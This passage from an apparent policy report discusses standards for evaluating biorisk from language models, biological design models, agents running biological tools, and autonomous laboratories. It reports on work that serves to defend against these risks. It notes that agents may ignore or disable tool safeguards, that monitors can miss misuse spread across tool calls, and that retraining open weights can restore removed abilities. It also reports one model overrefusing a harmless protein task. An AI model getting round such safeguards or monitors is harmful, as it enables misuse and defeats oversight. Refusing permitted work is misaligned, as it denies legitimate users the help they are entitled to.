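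Trusted access is the other main reply, but not everyone can get it. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories. The academic plan is open only to laboratories at US universities, and organisations elsewhere need a business agreement with OpenAI before they can apply. An independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poorer country may get only the stricter public model. A standard should therefore require developers to report how many legitimate applicants they turn away, as well as how many harmless questions their models refuse. Vetting is also an imperfect safeguard, because, as Marshall and colleagues point out, approved users can share their credentials and an identity check doesn't establish what someone intends to do.

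### Robustness

BioTIER tests models with direct questions in English and doesn't try to defeat the safeguards. A robustness test fills that gap by having skilled testers try to get past them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which FAR.AI proposes its own minimum standard for safeguards, finds that robustness varies greatly between companies and between areas of risk.

As with other red-teaming, a result of "no bypass found" means little unless the tester also reports how much effort went into looking for one. GovAI's proposal to report how the model performs after a bypass is also useful, because some bypasses may make the model less capable.

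Without an agreed test, disputes about how robust a model's safeguards are become hard to resolve. When Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public in 2026, some people feared that users could get around its safeguards and reach its offensive cyber capabilities. According to SecureBio, government officials passed on their concerns informally because no lasting system existed for evaluating the model.

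Even robust safeguards protect only the model they surround. Marshall and colleagues warn that a malicious user refused by one model can turn to a more permissive one. SecureBio estimated that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in capability. As Chan and colleagues point out, a developer can't enforce its safeguards once it has released a model's weights, so it would have to decide whether to release them based on what the model can do without safeguards.

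## What would a standard for biological models require?

Developers release most biological models with open weights and no safeguards, so a standard for these models has to depend mainly on what they can do. Epoch AI's survey, which Bengio and colleagues cite, found documented safeguards for only 3% of 375 biological tools, though some developers may have used safeguards without describing them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), submitted to NIST, describes the centre's own preliminary analysis, in which most biological models had open weights and the developers of the vast majority neither discussed nor used any biosecurity measure.

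### Why tests for language models do not carry over

Most biological models return a DNA or protein sequence, a three-dimensional structure, or a score, such as an estimate of how well a protein would work after a mutation. They don't answer questions in words, so an evaluator can't give them WMDP or the Virology Capabilities Test. BioTIER wouldn't work either because, as Chan and colleagues explain, these models can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request.

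Uplift trials are also a poor fit for biological models. In a trial of a protein design model, a control group of beginners with only the internet would probably make no progress, while a control group of specialists would use a rival design tool. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found it unclear what a standard control group would look like, and thinks such trials would miss the main danger, which is that these models could increase the maximum possible harm. Uplift matters more when a language model operates the biological model for the user. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can already manage the first steps of this.

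Red-teaming a biological model is riskier than red-teaming a language model, because it might produce a dangerous design that nobody had before, while a language model mostly repeats or explains existing knowledge. To find out whether the design worked, the evaluator would have to build it in a laboratory, which could be dangerous, or run it through software that predicts harm, which a hostile user could use to search for worse designs. The Johns Hopkins centre adds that other countries could mistake a government's tests of this kind for weapons research.

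A few large companies make the leading language models, while universities and firms of every size have made hundreds or thousands of biological models. These vary so much in design that one test may not run on all of them. A small academic group may have no biosecurity specialist and no budget for testing. It also has little reason to look for a dangerous capability, since finding one could bring stigma and leave the group holding hazardous information. Drug companies also worry that an outside evaluator might expose their intellectual property.

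More than 100 people, many of them academics who build biological models, have signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate AI systems for safety and security problems before release. But Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, who reviewed the field in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, knew of no published third-party assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures.

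### Which models need a test?

Nobody can test every biological model, and most of them pose little danger. The Johns Hopkins centre proposed that a model should get a risk review or a test before release if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer claims that it has a capability of concern;
- its developer trained it on highly sensitive biological data;
- its training used more than $10^{23}$ computing operations.

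The computing figure comes from the 2023 executive order, which required developers to report models above it if they had trained them mainly on biological sequences. The general threshold was a thousand times higher. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order, but the figure remains a useful example of how such a rule works. A common estimate of the computing used to train a model is

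$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of units of training data. For Evo 2, with its 40 billion parameters and nine trillion letters of DNA, $C$ is about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$, some 22 times the threshold. An invented specialist model with 100 million parameters, trained on ten billion letters from a single family of viruses, would need about $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold, yet the specialist model might be the more dangerous of the two.

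The usual criticism of computing thresholds is that computing power may not predict what a biological model can do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that computing power predicts the abilities of chatbots well, but that it is unclear how well it predicts those of biological tools. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends also considering the amount and kind of training data. The Johns Hopkins centre would keep the threshold, because the largest models are likely to be the most capable in general, but would revise it regularly and never rely on it alone.

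Under the centre's definition, data are highly sensitive only if they meet two conditions. They must concern a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or that someone could foreseeably modify so that it could. They must also relate to a dangerous property, such as how easily the pathogen spreads, how ill it makes people, or how it escapes immunity and treatment. The centre concedes that this definition may be too narrow, because a model trained on ordinary data might generalise to a dangerous task. Regulators also have no ready way to check what data a developer used for training, so the centre asked the US AI Safety Institute to develop tools for detecting sensitive data in training sets.

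The condition about claims is the easiest to apply, because scientists advertise what their models can do. But it would reward developers for describing their models vaguely, and it would miss abilities that nobody would advertise, such as designing DNA that evades synthesis screening. Four invented models show how the three conditions work together.

| Invented model | Claims a capability of concern | Sensitive data | Above $10^{23}$ operations | Tested? |
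|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large genome model, trained without human viruses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small model built to predict how a pandemic virus will escape vaccines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Medium-sized model that designs industrial enzymes | No | No | No | No |
| Medium-sized protein model that happens to predict viral escape well, though nobody has tried it | No | No | No | No |

Nobody would test the last model, although it has the same ability as the second. A short, cheap screening test for every model that generates or scores proteins would partly close this gap.

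All of this depends on a list of capabilities of concern. Pannu and colleagues drew theirs from decades of debate over dual-use research, and it includes designing virus variants that evade immunity. They reject the older approach of listing dangerous pathogens, though they would still use such lists to control access to the organisms themselves. A pathogen list gives developers a clear rule to follow, but modern biotechnology combines parts of different organisms, and an AI model might design something that appears on no list. Pathogen lists can also give a false sense of security.

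Like Hopkins, they would start with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, and they include similar events in animals and plants. A toxin or a disease that doesn't spread can kill many people, but the harm is self-limiting, whereas a contagious pathogen may be impossible to stop. This priority makes the testing manageable, but a standard built on their list would, at least at first, do little to address toxins, which protein design models may be better at designing than whole viruses.

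### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to rank existing tools. Their *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) relies more on experts' assessments and published information than on running each model. The researchers first defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They then searched the literature, asked experts for suggestions and made some targeted searches. From the results they picked 367 tools that might have leading capabilities, then narrowed these to 57 that covered different tasks and designs.

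RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scored each of 57 tools on capabilities that would help with misuse and on how mature and available the tool was. It then combined the two scores to place each tool in one of three groups. Thirteen tools were rated "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

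Chan and colleagues report that the search found 1,107 tools from 76 countries, though Zakaria's slides give 1,131. Developers had released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Of the 57 tools assessed in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Eight of the 13 most concerning tools (61.5%) were fully open. The researchers found no correlation between a tool's capability for misuse and its accessibility, which suggests that developers had not been restricting their riskier tools.

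The 57 tools are a small set chosen for variety, so these results don't mean that 23% of all 1,107 tools are dangerous. One tool more or fewer would change the 61.5% by almost eight points. Finding no correlation among 57 tools is also only limited evidence that none exists. But eight of the high-concern tools are open, which is enough to show that developers don't reliably restrict dangerous models on their own.

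A standard couldn't adopt the Index's score unchanged, because the score depends partly on availability. If two models had identical abilities, an open one would score higher than one available only to vetted scientists. That is sensible for a government ranking today's risks, but a developer still deciding whether to publish the weights needs a separate measure of capability, or a score for each way of releasing the model. RAND is planning a calculator that could help. Developers would enter their model's characteristics and release plans, and get a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. RAND says the calculator will not work as a safety certificate.

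The Index also doesn't disclose which 57 tools it covers, an omission that *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, criticizes. There is a good reason for secrecy, since a public list of Red tools would direct a hostile user to the eight that anyone can download. But outsiders can't check the scores, and a standard with consequences for developers would need to let them see and contest their results privately.

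### Tying thresholds to responses

A score is of limited use if nobody has decided what should follow from it. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in December, proposes an "if-then" framework that defines thresholds for several hazardous capabilities of biological tools. It matches each capability to policy responses, including steps that governments can take before the capability arrives. According to the report, no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and present rules can't respond in near real time. Experts at an earlier workshop had strongly supported this kind of framework, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*.

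Immune escape is a good example of how such a rule would work. The Johns Hopkins centre describes EVEscape, a system that anticipated how the virus behind COVID-19 would change during the pandemic. Vaccine developers want this ability, but so might someone trying to make a virus that existing vaccines don't stop. An evaluator can test for it by giving a model only data from before a certain date and checking its forecasts against mutations that later spread. This is safe because those mutations have already occurred naturally.

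A rule for this capability might have three levels. The numbers and responses here are invented and are not RAND's.

| If the model correctly forecasts ... | Then ... |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20% of the mutations that later spread | The developer may publish the weights |
| 20% to 50% | An outside reviewer examines the model before anyone publishes the weights, and the government prepares a secure service to host stronger ones |
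| More than 50% | The developer offers the model only through that service, to vetted users, with vaccine researchers first in line |

The middle level matters most in practice. If the government waited until a model passed 50% to start building a hosting service, the developer would have nowhere to put the model and might publish it anyway. A rule like this also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model that flagged every possible mutation would count as forecasting all those that later spread, yet be useless.

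If-then rules have a practical advantage over a general restriction because they place no burden on scientists until a model reaches the threshold. Their weakness is that a model may be found to have reached it only after release. RAND's planned observatory, for example, will track new tools as they emerge, when the weights of many will already be public. This monitoring can warn policymakers about later models, but a model has to be tested before publication for the result to affect its release.

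### What a standard could require

The safest tests use data that already exist. In deep mutational scanning, biologists make many mutated versions of a protein and measure how well each works. A collection called ProteinGym brings together 217 of these datasets, and developers already use it to show how good their models are. An evaluator has the model rank the mutations without special training and compares its ranking with the laboratory's. The usual score is a rank correlation,

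$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of mutations and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of mutation $i$. If a model ranks five mutations correctly except for swapping the top two and the bottom two, the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8. Random guessing would average 0.

The developers of ESM3, a large protein model, turned this performance test into a safety test. They compared a version trained with sequences related to worrying viruses with one trained without them. The filtered version was worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but not much worse on other proteins. The Johns Hopkins centre wants a similar test for every model that generates sequences or structures, and would add it to a standard suite that small groups could run easily. Where a laboratory test is unavoidable, the centre would use a harmless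 microbe as a stand-in.

Such proxy tests are cheap and create no dangerous designs, but they have two limits. First, Chan and colleagues warn that a model can do well on some sequence benchmarks by using simple patterns, such as a sequence's length or how often each letter occurs. A standard should require evaluators to check that the model still scores well after they control for these patterns. Second, predicting a mutation's effect is easier than designing a working virus. Evo and Evo 2 produced 16 of the working AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, but later research found that Evo 2's viruses stayed close to known sequences. Nobody knows how well such results apply to viruses that infect people.

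The safeguard that developers of biological models have used most visibly is excluding dangerous data from training. Evo's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and ESM3's developers removed viral sequences and more than 9,000 keywords associated with viruses and toxins. The evidence that this works is mixed. ESM3's developers found a loss of ability in their own test, but in one study, removing whole categories of protein shapes from the training data of OpenFold, which predicts protein structures, had little effect on how well it handled those shapes.

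Excluding data from training offers even less protection when a model's weights are open, because others can train the model further. Within weeks of Evo's release, other scientists had trained it on viral data. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an earlier version of Pannu and colleagues' paper, concluded that the exclusion had done little to reduce real-world risk. Researchers later retrained Evo 2 in the same way and recovered a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants. Others got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large share of attempts, even though its training data had been filtered. Developers can also try to lock open weights so that retraining works less well, but informed attackers have recovered some of the locked abilities. A standard that gave credit for exclusion should therefore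 require developers of open models to test them again after retraining.

Restricting access to new data may be more useful. Pannu and colleagues say that a lack of good data on what sequences do, as opposed to the sequences themselves, still limits the models. The Johns Hopkins centre proposes keeping newly generated sensitive data out of public databases and letting researchers apply for access. This is one of the few measures that could limit models whose weights are already public, since nobody can retrain a model on data they can't get. It would not affect data that are already online, and scientists who study outbreaks need to share new data quickly.

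Managed access works much like OpenAI's trusted access for GPT-Rosalind. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* describes a range between fully open and fully closed. Google DeepMind chose an option in between for AlphaFold 3, publishing the code for non-commercial use but giving out the weights only on request. It restricts another model, AlphaProteo, to selected researchers. NTI summarises its framework for managed access in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*. The framework has three parts: levels of risk, tiers of access to match them, and ways to check that users are legitimate.

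A developer who hosts a model can also release it in stages, starting with a few vetted groups and widening access if no problems appear. It can tighten the rules later if, for example, a new language model makes the biological model easier to use. Small academic groups would struggle to do all this, so the Johns Hopkins centre suggests using the commercial platforms that already host many models. Records of what users design could help investigators trace misuse, but Berke, Kilian and colleagues warn in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (2026) that institutions have limited capacity to review such records and act on them.

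Review before publication would have a person check a finished model before it goes online. By then, the scientists have spent their grant and need the paper, so a reviewer who objects is asking them to give up months of work. The Johns Hopkins centre therefore proposes reviewing models while they are still being planned. Scientists would describe the model's likely capabilities, risks and benefits to their funder and to a panel of AI and biosecurity experts, who could require safeguards or refuse the project. The centre based this proposal on US policy for dangerous pathogen research. That policy applied only to federally funded work, but the proposal would also cover private developers.

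Early review takes the fewest resources, but the reviewers have to guess what a model will be able to do. Proxy tests replace the guess with a measurement, and managed access gives the developer a way to respond to a bad result. It seems sensible to use all three in that order, with a short review for any project that might meet one of the centre's conditions, a proxy test of the finished model if the review raises concerns, and managed access if the model crosses a threshold. Data exclusion could add some protection to a hosted model, but it shouldn't by itself justify open release.

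### The case against a standard

One objection is that the danger is still hypothetical. *AI and Biorisk*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that AI-generated designs are digital predictions and don't cause physical harm by themselves. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) traces the stages of an attack from a bad intention to a living agent that has been grown and tested, and a biological model helps with only some of them. Of the example capabilities that Pannu and colleagues listed, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. On this view, governments would do better to strengthen synthesis screening and laboratory rules, which protect against dangerous designs whether or not AI produced them.

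Screening does deserve priority, but it isn't enough on its own. It works mainly by comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, and researchers have shown that AI-redesigned proteins could get past some screening software. The software's suppliers then improved it, and will probably have to do so again. Pannu and colleagues also noted in 2024 that a published design is available to people in countries that don't require screening. The lack of present danger is a good argument against restricting all biological models now, but a much weaker one against cheap proxy tests, because anyone would need those tests to find out that the danger had become real.

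A stronger objection is that restrictions would harm science, because openness lets other scientists check a model, improve it and adapt it to problems its makers never considered. Pannu and colleagues and the Johns Hopkins centre reply that restrictions should reach very few models. The centre expects the vast majority to stay fully open, and it wants government grants to include money for testing. Whether restrictions would reach so few models depends on the thresholds. The Global Risk Index rated 13 of 57 leading tools Red, so restricting every Red tool would affect almost a quarter of these leading tools, which may be the ones scientists value most.

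A standard would come too late to control present capabilities, since nobody can recall the open tools that already exist, and someone who wants a dangerous design will use those instead of hosted models. But the tools go out of date quickly. According to Zakaria, most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the assessment. If that pace continued, a rule that covered only new releases could reach most of the leading tools within a few years.

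A harder problem is that the 57 tools came from 24 countries, so a rule in one country would leave developers in the others free to publish. The EU's AI Act doesn't help much because, as Pannu and colleagues note, it exempts models used only for scientific research. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, suggests that if Britain wants the benefits of these tools, it may have to make society better able to cope with wide access to them. Governments should probably do this whatever they decide about testing, but it can't replace testing, because a developer can publish a model in an afternoon and preparing for a new kind of threat takes years.

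### What is agreed and what is not

Specialists who have proposed rules for biological models broadly agree that:

- evaluators should start with capabilities that could cause a pandemic;
- computing power alone is a poor guide to which models are dangerous;
- evaluators should use harmless proxies wherever they can, and avoid creating dangerous designs;
- a test or review has to happen before the weights become public;
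- excluding data from training is not sufficient protection for an open model;
- most biological models should remain open.

No standards body or regulator has yet specified:

- which proxy tests a developer must run, or what score is too high;
- which datasets or families of viruses developers should leave out of training;
- how much retraining an evaluator should try before calling an open model safe;
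- what level of access should follow from each test result, and who vets the users;
- who runs and pays for the tests when the developer is a small academic group;
- what anyone should do about dangerous tools that are already open.

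## What changes when an agent operates biological models?

An agent can run a biological model for someone who could not run it alone. Most of these models have no simple interface. The user has to choose a suitable one, install it, put the data in the right format, run it from a command line and judge whether the output makes sense. A beginner usually gets stuck at one of these steps, but an agent can write the code, read the error messages and try again. An evaluator might reasonably decide that a powerful design model is of little use to beginners who have no agent.

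Testing language models and biological models separately can miss risks that arise when an agent combines them. A language model might answer too few virology questions to cross its developer's threshold but still program well enough to operate a protein design model. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) warns that the combination may create capabilities "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation". An agent could help beginners cause harm just by reducing the expertise needed to use existing tools. For experts, it could increase the maximum possible harm by coordinating several tools and searching more designs than a team could by hand.

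The Forum also thinks agents may become able to approximate a restricted biological model from published papers and open software. Managed access would then protect less than its designers expect, and the Forum wants evaluators to test for this ability too.

### RAND's test of seven agents

In June 2026 Lee and colleagues published tests of agents built on seven language models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. The last three have open weights. The researchers first tested whether the agents could choose a suitable biological tool for a job, then whether they could operate one.

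The first test had 61 questions, each asked once with 53 options and once with none. Thirty-two were direct questions about which software performs a certain function, such as generating protein structures. Six of the seven agents scored above 80% on these when given the options. The other 29 questions described a particular project that carried some risk, and many scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the second may have been harder.

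The second test used two tools that RAND's earlier index had rated as high priorities. One was EVEscape, which predicts which mutations would help a virus escape immunity. Lee and colleagues removed the tables of results from the published paper and its code, then asked the agents to recompute some of the results and add up the scores for one variant. An answer counted only if it was within 0.01 of the correct total. The task produced no new information about any virus. Most of the agents that attempted it did well, though not on every attempt, and they often failed because of a single mistake in an otherwise sensible approach.

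In the other case study, the agents used ESM3 to design new versions of two proteins, the harmless green fluorescent protein and a surface protein from influenza. The researchers checked whether an agent had used the right parts of the software and whether its design met basic requirements, such as the correct length. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generally did well on the fluorescent protein, and the open-weight models did about as well. The task was too basic to show whether the open-weight models are equally good at design. The agents had more trouble with the influenza protein, partly because its data were spread across two databases. Nobody made any of the proteins, so the study shows that agents can run ESM3 but not that their designs would work.

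Adding biological detail to the prompt improved results for the fluorescent protein but seemed to worsen them for the influenza protein. Lee and colleagues suspect that the extra detail shifted the agents' attention from one database to the other. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a single expert prompt will elicit an agent's best performance.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, probably two of the strongest models in the study, refused or were blocked by filters on most of the tasks that involved viruses. Their scores on those tasks therefore reflect their safeguards much more than their abilities. Refusals also depended on the software around the model. Opus 4.7 sometimes refused the harmless fluorescent protein task when it ran inside Cursor, a commercial coding agent, but never in the researchers' standard set-up. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) reports the opposite problem, in which biological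 agents complied with harmful requests that their underlying models refused when used alone. Testing a model's safeguards without the agent software is therefore a poor way to predict how the agent will respond.

### ABLE

In the SecureBio benchmark *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could redesign a protein from a virus that infects people, using the design tool ProteinMPNN and results from AlphaFold 3. They withheld the name of the virus and the property to be changed. In one task, agents plan the whole project. Eight more tasks cover its stages, from finding the protein's structure to running the design tool and picking the best designs. Each agent tried every task ten times, and each answer was scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

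Seven of the 15 models refused every task: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5. The other eight were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS 120B. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best. Both were perfect at finding and preparing the structure and at choosing tools, but weak at deciding how to change the protein.

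Cai and colleagues credit only Gemini 3 Pro with "workflow success", which means a perfect score at least once on each of the eight stages. It doesn't mean that the agent ever completed the project from start to finish. They suggest estimating that chance by multiplying the success rates for the stages:

$$1.0 \times 1.0 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 1.0 \times 0.5 \times 1.0 \times 0.6 = 0.027.$$

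One attempt at the whole project would succeed about 2.7% of the time. If attempts are independent, a hundred would produce at least one success about 94% of the time. A user who could recognise a correct result at each stage would need only ten tries per stage for about the same chance. Many beginners couldn't recognise a correct result, so the same agent might be far more useful to a trained biologist who had never used these tools.

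Unlike the RAND study, the benchmark includes a human comparison. Eleven experts in protein design or related fields did three of the tasks without AI. They averaged 0.86 at running ProteinMPNN, level with Claude Sonnet 4. They scored lower than the two best agents at choosing among finished designs (0.70 against 0.90 and 0.92) and at planning (0.55 against 0.88 for both). The planning result should be read with some caution, because the experts had only an hour and the main score rewarded completeness. All the models were much worse at supplying the details of a plan.

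Neither study measured uplift, because neither compared beginners working with an agent to beginners working without one. Cai and colleagues recommend a trial that makes this comparison. If the task were a harmless design problem, the trial would need no laboratory, so evaluators could probably repeat it more often than a trial like Active Site's.

Both studies also omit current models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The newest models RAND tested were from April 2026, and the newest models in ABLE refused to take part. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a more recent benchmark of biological design, tests agents with and without specialised tools to show how much the tools add. Even without them, every model beat the average baseline. Some of the ability that evaluators attribute to the combination of language model and tools may therefore come from the language model alone.

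### The conditions a standard has to fix

Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, call agent evaluations promising but sensitive to interpretation. Three of the four authors also worked on RAND's study of the seven agents. Drawing on their own evaluations, the four argue that choices in defining, designing, running, scoring and documenting a test determine what its result implies about risk, and that evaluators often don't state those choices. The two studies made different choices on several points.

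| Condition | Lee and colleagues (case studies) | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tools supplied | Web search, coding tools and the biological tool, already installed | Web search and the software for each stage, already installed |
| Time and budget | Four hours and 150 or 200 messages per attempt | High reasoning effort or 16,000 reasoning tokens |
| Human help | None after the first prompt | None during a task, but each prompt supplied any correct answers needed from earlier stages |
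| Attempts | Ten for each version of a task | Ten for each task |
| Partial success | None for EVEscape's total; separate checks for ESM3 | A score from 0 to 1 for each task |
| Refusals | Counted as failures and shown separately | Left out of the average scores |

NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, already gives outside evaluators some guidance, including on elicitation. It builds on NIST's work. NTI plans to work out with its working group which conditions evaluators must hold constant and which they need only report.

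The right tools and budget depend on the purpose of the test. In its advice on outside evaluations, OpenAI distinguishes between testing the most a system can do and comparing two systems under controlled conditions. The first requires the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably have, and the second requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for both systems. A release decision needs the first kind of test. A standard could require the evaluator to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving, since a low score may otherwise only mean that the test ended too early. It should also specify whether the agent has to install the biological model itself, a step that can stop a beginner and that both studies skipped.

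Rules on human help could change the results even more. Grok 4.3 often abandoned the ESM3 task because its computer had no graphics processor, despite instructions that it didn't need one. A user could have corrected it in a sentence. In ABLE, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29 at running ProteinMPNN, but 0.97 when Cai and colleagues left out the runs in which it stopped early. Kimi K2's average rose from 0.48 to 0.96. Only a handful of runs remained, but leaving out the others moves both models from well below the human experts to above them. Lee and colleagues think that testing without human help probably understates the risk. A fair rule might let the evaluator tell an agent to continue or to check its work, but not help it with the biology.

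How evaluators score partial success can also change which agent looks more dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged about 0.8 across ABLE's eight stages. But Claude Sonnet 4 scores zero on the estimate for the whole project, because it never fully identified the parts of the protein that had to stay the same. This weakness would hardly affect a user who already knew those parts. Evaluators should therefore publish the result for each stage, the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts. They should also report refusals separately from failed attempts.

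### Who should test the pair?

The agent and the biological model usually have different makers. Suppose a university published a model for designing enzymes in 2024, when few people outside the field could run it. Two years later, Developer A releases an agent that runs it easily. Beginners can now use the model, even though the university has not changed it and Developer A has done no biology.

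Developer A should do the test in this case, because its release creates the new risk. It probably has more money and engineers than the university, and it can switch off its own model's refusals. Seven models refused everything in ABLE, so SecureBio could not learn anything about their abilities from it. An outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to measure such a model properly.

No developer can test its agent with more than a thousand biological tools, but it could use a small panel, starting with the 13 that the Global Risk Index rated Red. The names of those tools are not public, so a government body such as CAISI would have to maintain the panel and share it with developers in confidence. This would also make it harder for developers to choose tools that their agents use badly.

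If the university were releasing its model now and the model might cross a threshold, the university would also have a duty to test it with a strong, currently available agent before publishing the weights. The test would cost far less than a laboratory trial, and a public body could run it for a group that lacks the staff. But the university can't foresee what next year's agents will do, so agent developers would have to repeat the test as their products improve. A company that sells an agent and biological tools as one product should test that product, since it chose the set-up.

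The Frontier Model Forum is less definite about who should do the testing. It wants evaluators to test agents and tools in combination, and considers some developers of leading AI models "well-positioned" to evaluate the risks, but stresses that no single organisation can manage them. That is true, but a standard that makes everyone responsible for the test may result in nobody running it, and the Forum's members make many of the agents.

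The brief contains good reasons to give the agent's developer the larger share. The Forum cites experimental work suggesting that safeguards built into a biological tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. A developer that hosts an agent can also watch how it uses tools after release, though the Forum notes that a monitor built for chatbots could miss signs of misuse, which may be spread across tool calls, code and data access.

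None of this monitoring is possible when someone runs an open-weight agent with an open biological model on their own computer. The developer of an open-weight agent therefore has the strongest reason to run the panel before release, with refusals removed and the best tools installed, because users can make both changes later.

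## What would a standard for autonomous laboratories require?

The agents that RAND and SecureBio tested produced only designs on a computer. In an autonomous laboratory, robots can also make what the agent designed and measure whether it works. No standards body or regulator has issued a standard for evaluating biorisk in these laboratories. So far there are only proposals for checking customers and experiments, and general laboratory and export rules that cover some automated laboratories.

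### What the laboratories can do now

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment. *Nature* published its developers' paper on November 4, 2026. AI agents share the work of searching the literature, choosing reagents, designing the protocol, writing code for the instruments and revising the plan after each result (Jiang, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026), AutoDNA's yields in DNA synthesis were comparable to experts' yields. In another demonstration, AutoDNA used 11,382 hardware operations to write digital information into DNA, store the DNA, sequence it and recover the information exactly.

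Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. All the demonstrations used DNA or similar molecules, and none involved handling living cells or animals.

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a cloud laboratory in Boston, gave GPT-5 the narrower job of finding a cheaper way to make a harmless fluorescent protein in an extract of broken-up bacteria, without living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed them and measured the protein, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports testing 29,527 recipes on 480 plates over six months. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein,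 40% less than the previous record of $698.

It's hard to tell how much of that saving came from GPT-5. Staff prepared and loaded the materials, and they changed several stock solutions when the robots dispensed them unreliably. After the third of six rounds, they also improved the bacterial extract and the DNA. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access and a paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can say which change mattered most because so many were made at once. The record figure comes from reactions that staff ran by hand in small tubes.

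Neither project tested whether a beginner could use the laboratory to do something they couldn't otherwise do, and neither attempted dangerous work. The people giving the instructions had built the systems or worked closely with those who had. Neither project involved growing cells or producing viruses, which were among the core tasks in Active Site's trial. Robots have grown cells in other projects, such as BioMARS, but that does not show how much an autonomous laboratory would help someone with no training.

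Few laboratories sell this kind of access. RAND researchers counted 15 cloud-laboratory organisations worldwide in 2025, but most appear to have been private platforms that outside scientists couldn't use. In early 2026 only a handful of companies offered a general biology service, chiefly Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo, and Strateos was shifting towards installing its software at clients' own sites. New customers usually had to work with the provider's staff to translate an experiment into the laboratory's software, which gave staff a chance to ask what the experiment was for. Agents that can do the translation would make the service easier to use, but staff would lose that chance to ask.

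### Operational safety and biosecurity

Both laboratories check an experiment before running it. AutoDNA runs the instrument code in a simulation, which might catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. Ginkgo's software rejects a plate if, for example, it has the wrong layout, lacks the required controls or calls for a volume outside the permitted range.

These checks show whether the instruments can carry out the design, but not whether anyone should. James Zou of Stanford University drew this distinction in a commentary on AutoDNA in *Nature*, writing that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity", and Turner also discusses it. A competent program for a dangerous experiment would pass the simulation as easily as a harmless one. Good operational checks could even help a malicious beginner by correcting mistakes that might otherwise have ruined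 the attempt.

A simulation doesn't fully establish operational safety either. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent problems of biological experiments. Correct code will still give a bad result if someone loads a contaminated bottle.

Ginkgo's project had a biosecurity safeguard built into the task. Staff chose the DNA and controlled the list of ingredients, so GPT-5 could vary the recipe but could not choose a different protein. AutoDNA takes much more open-ended requests, so a laboratory like that needs a separate way to decide which experiments are acceptable.

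### One request, five checks

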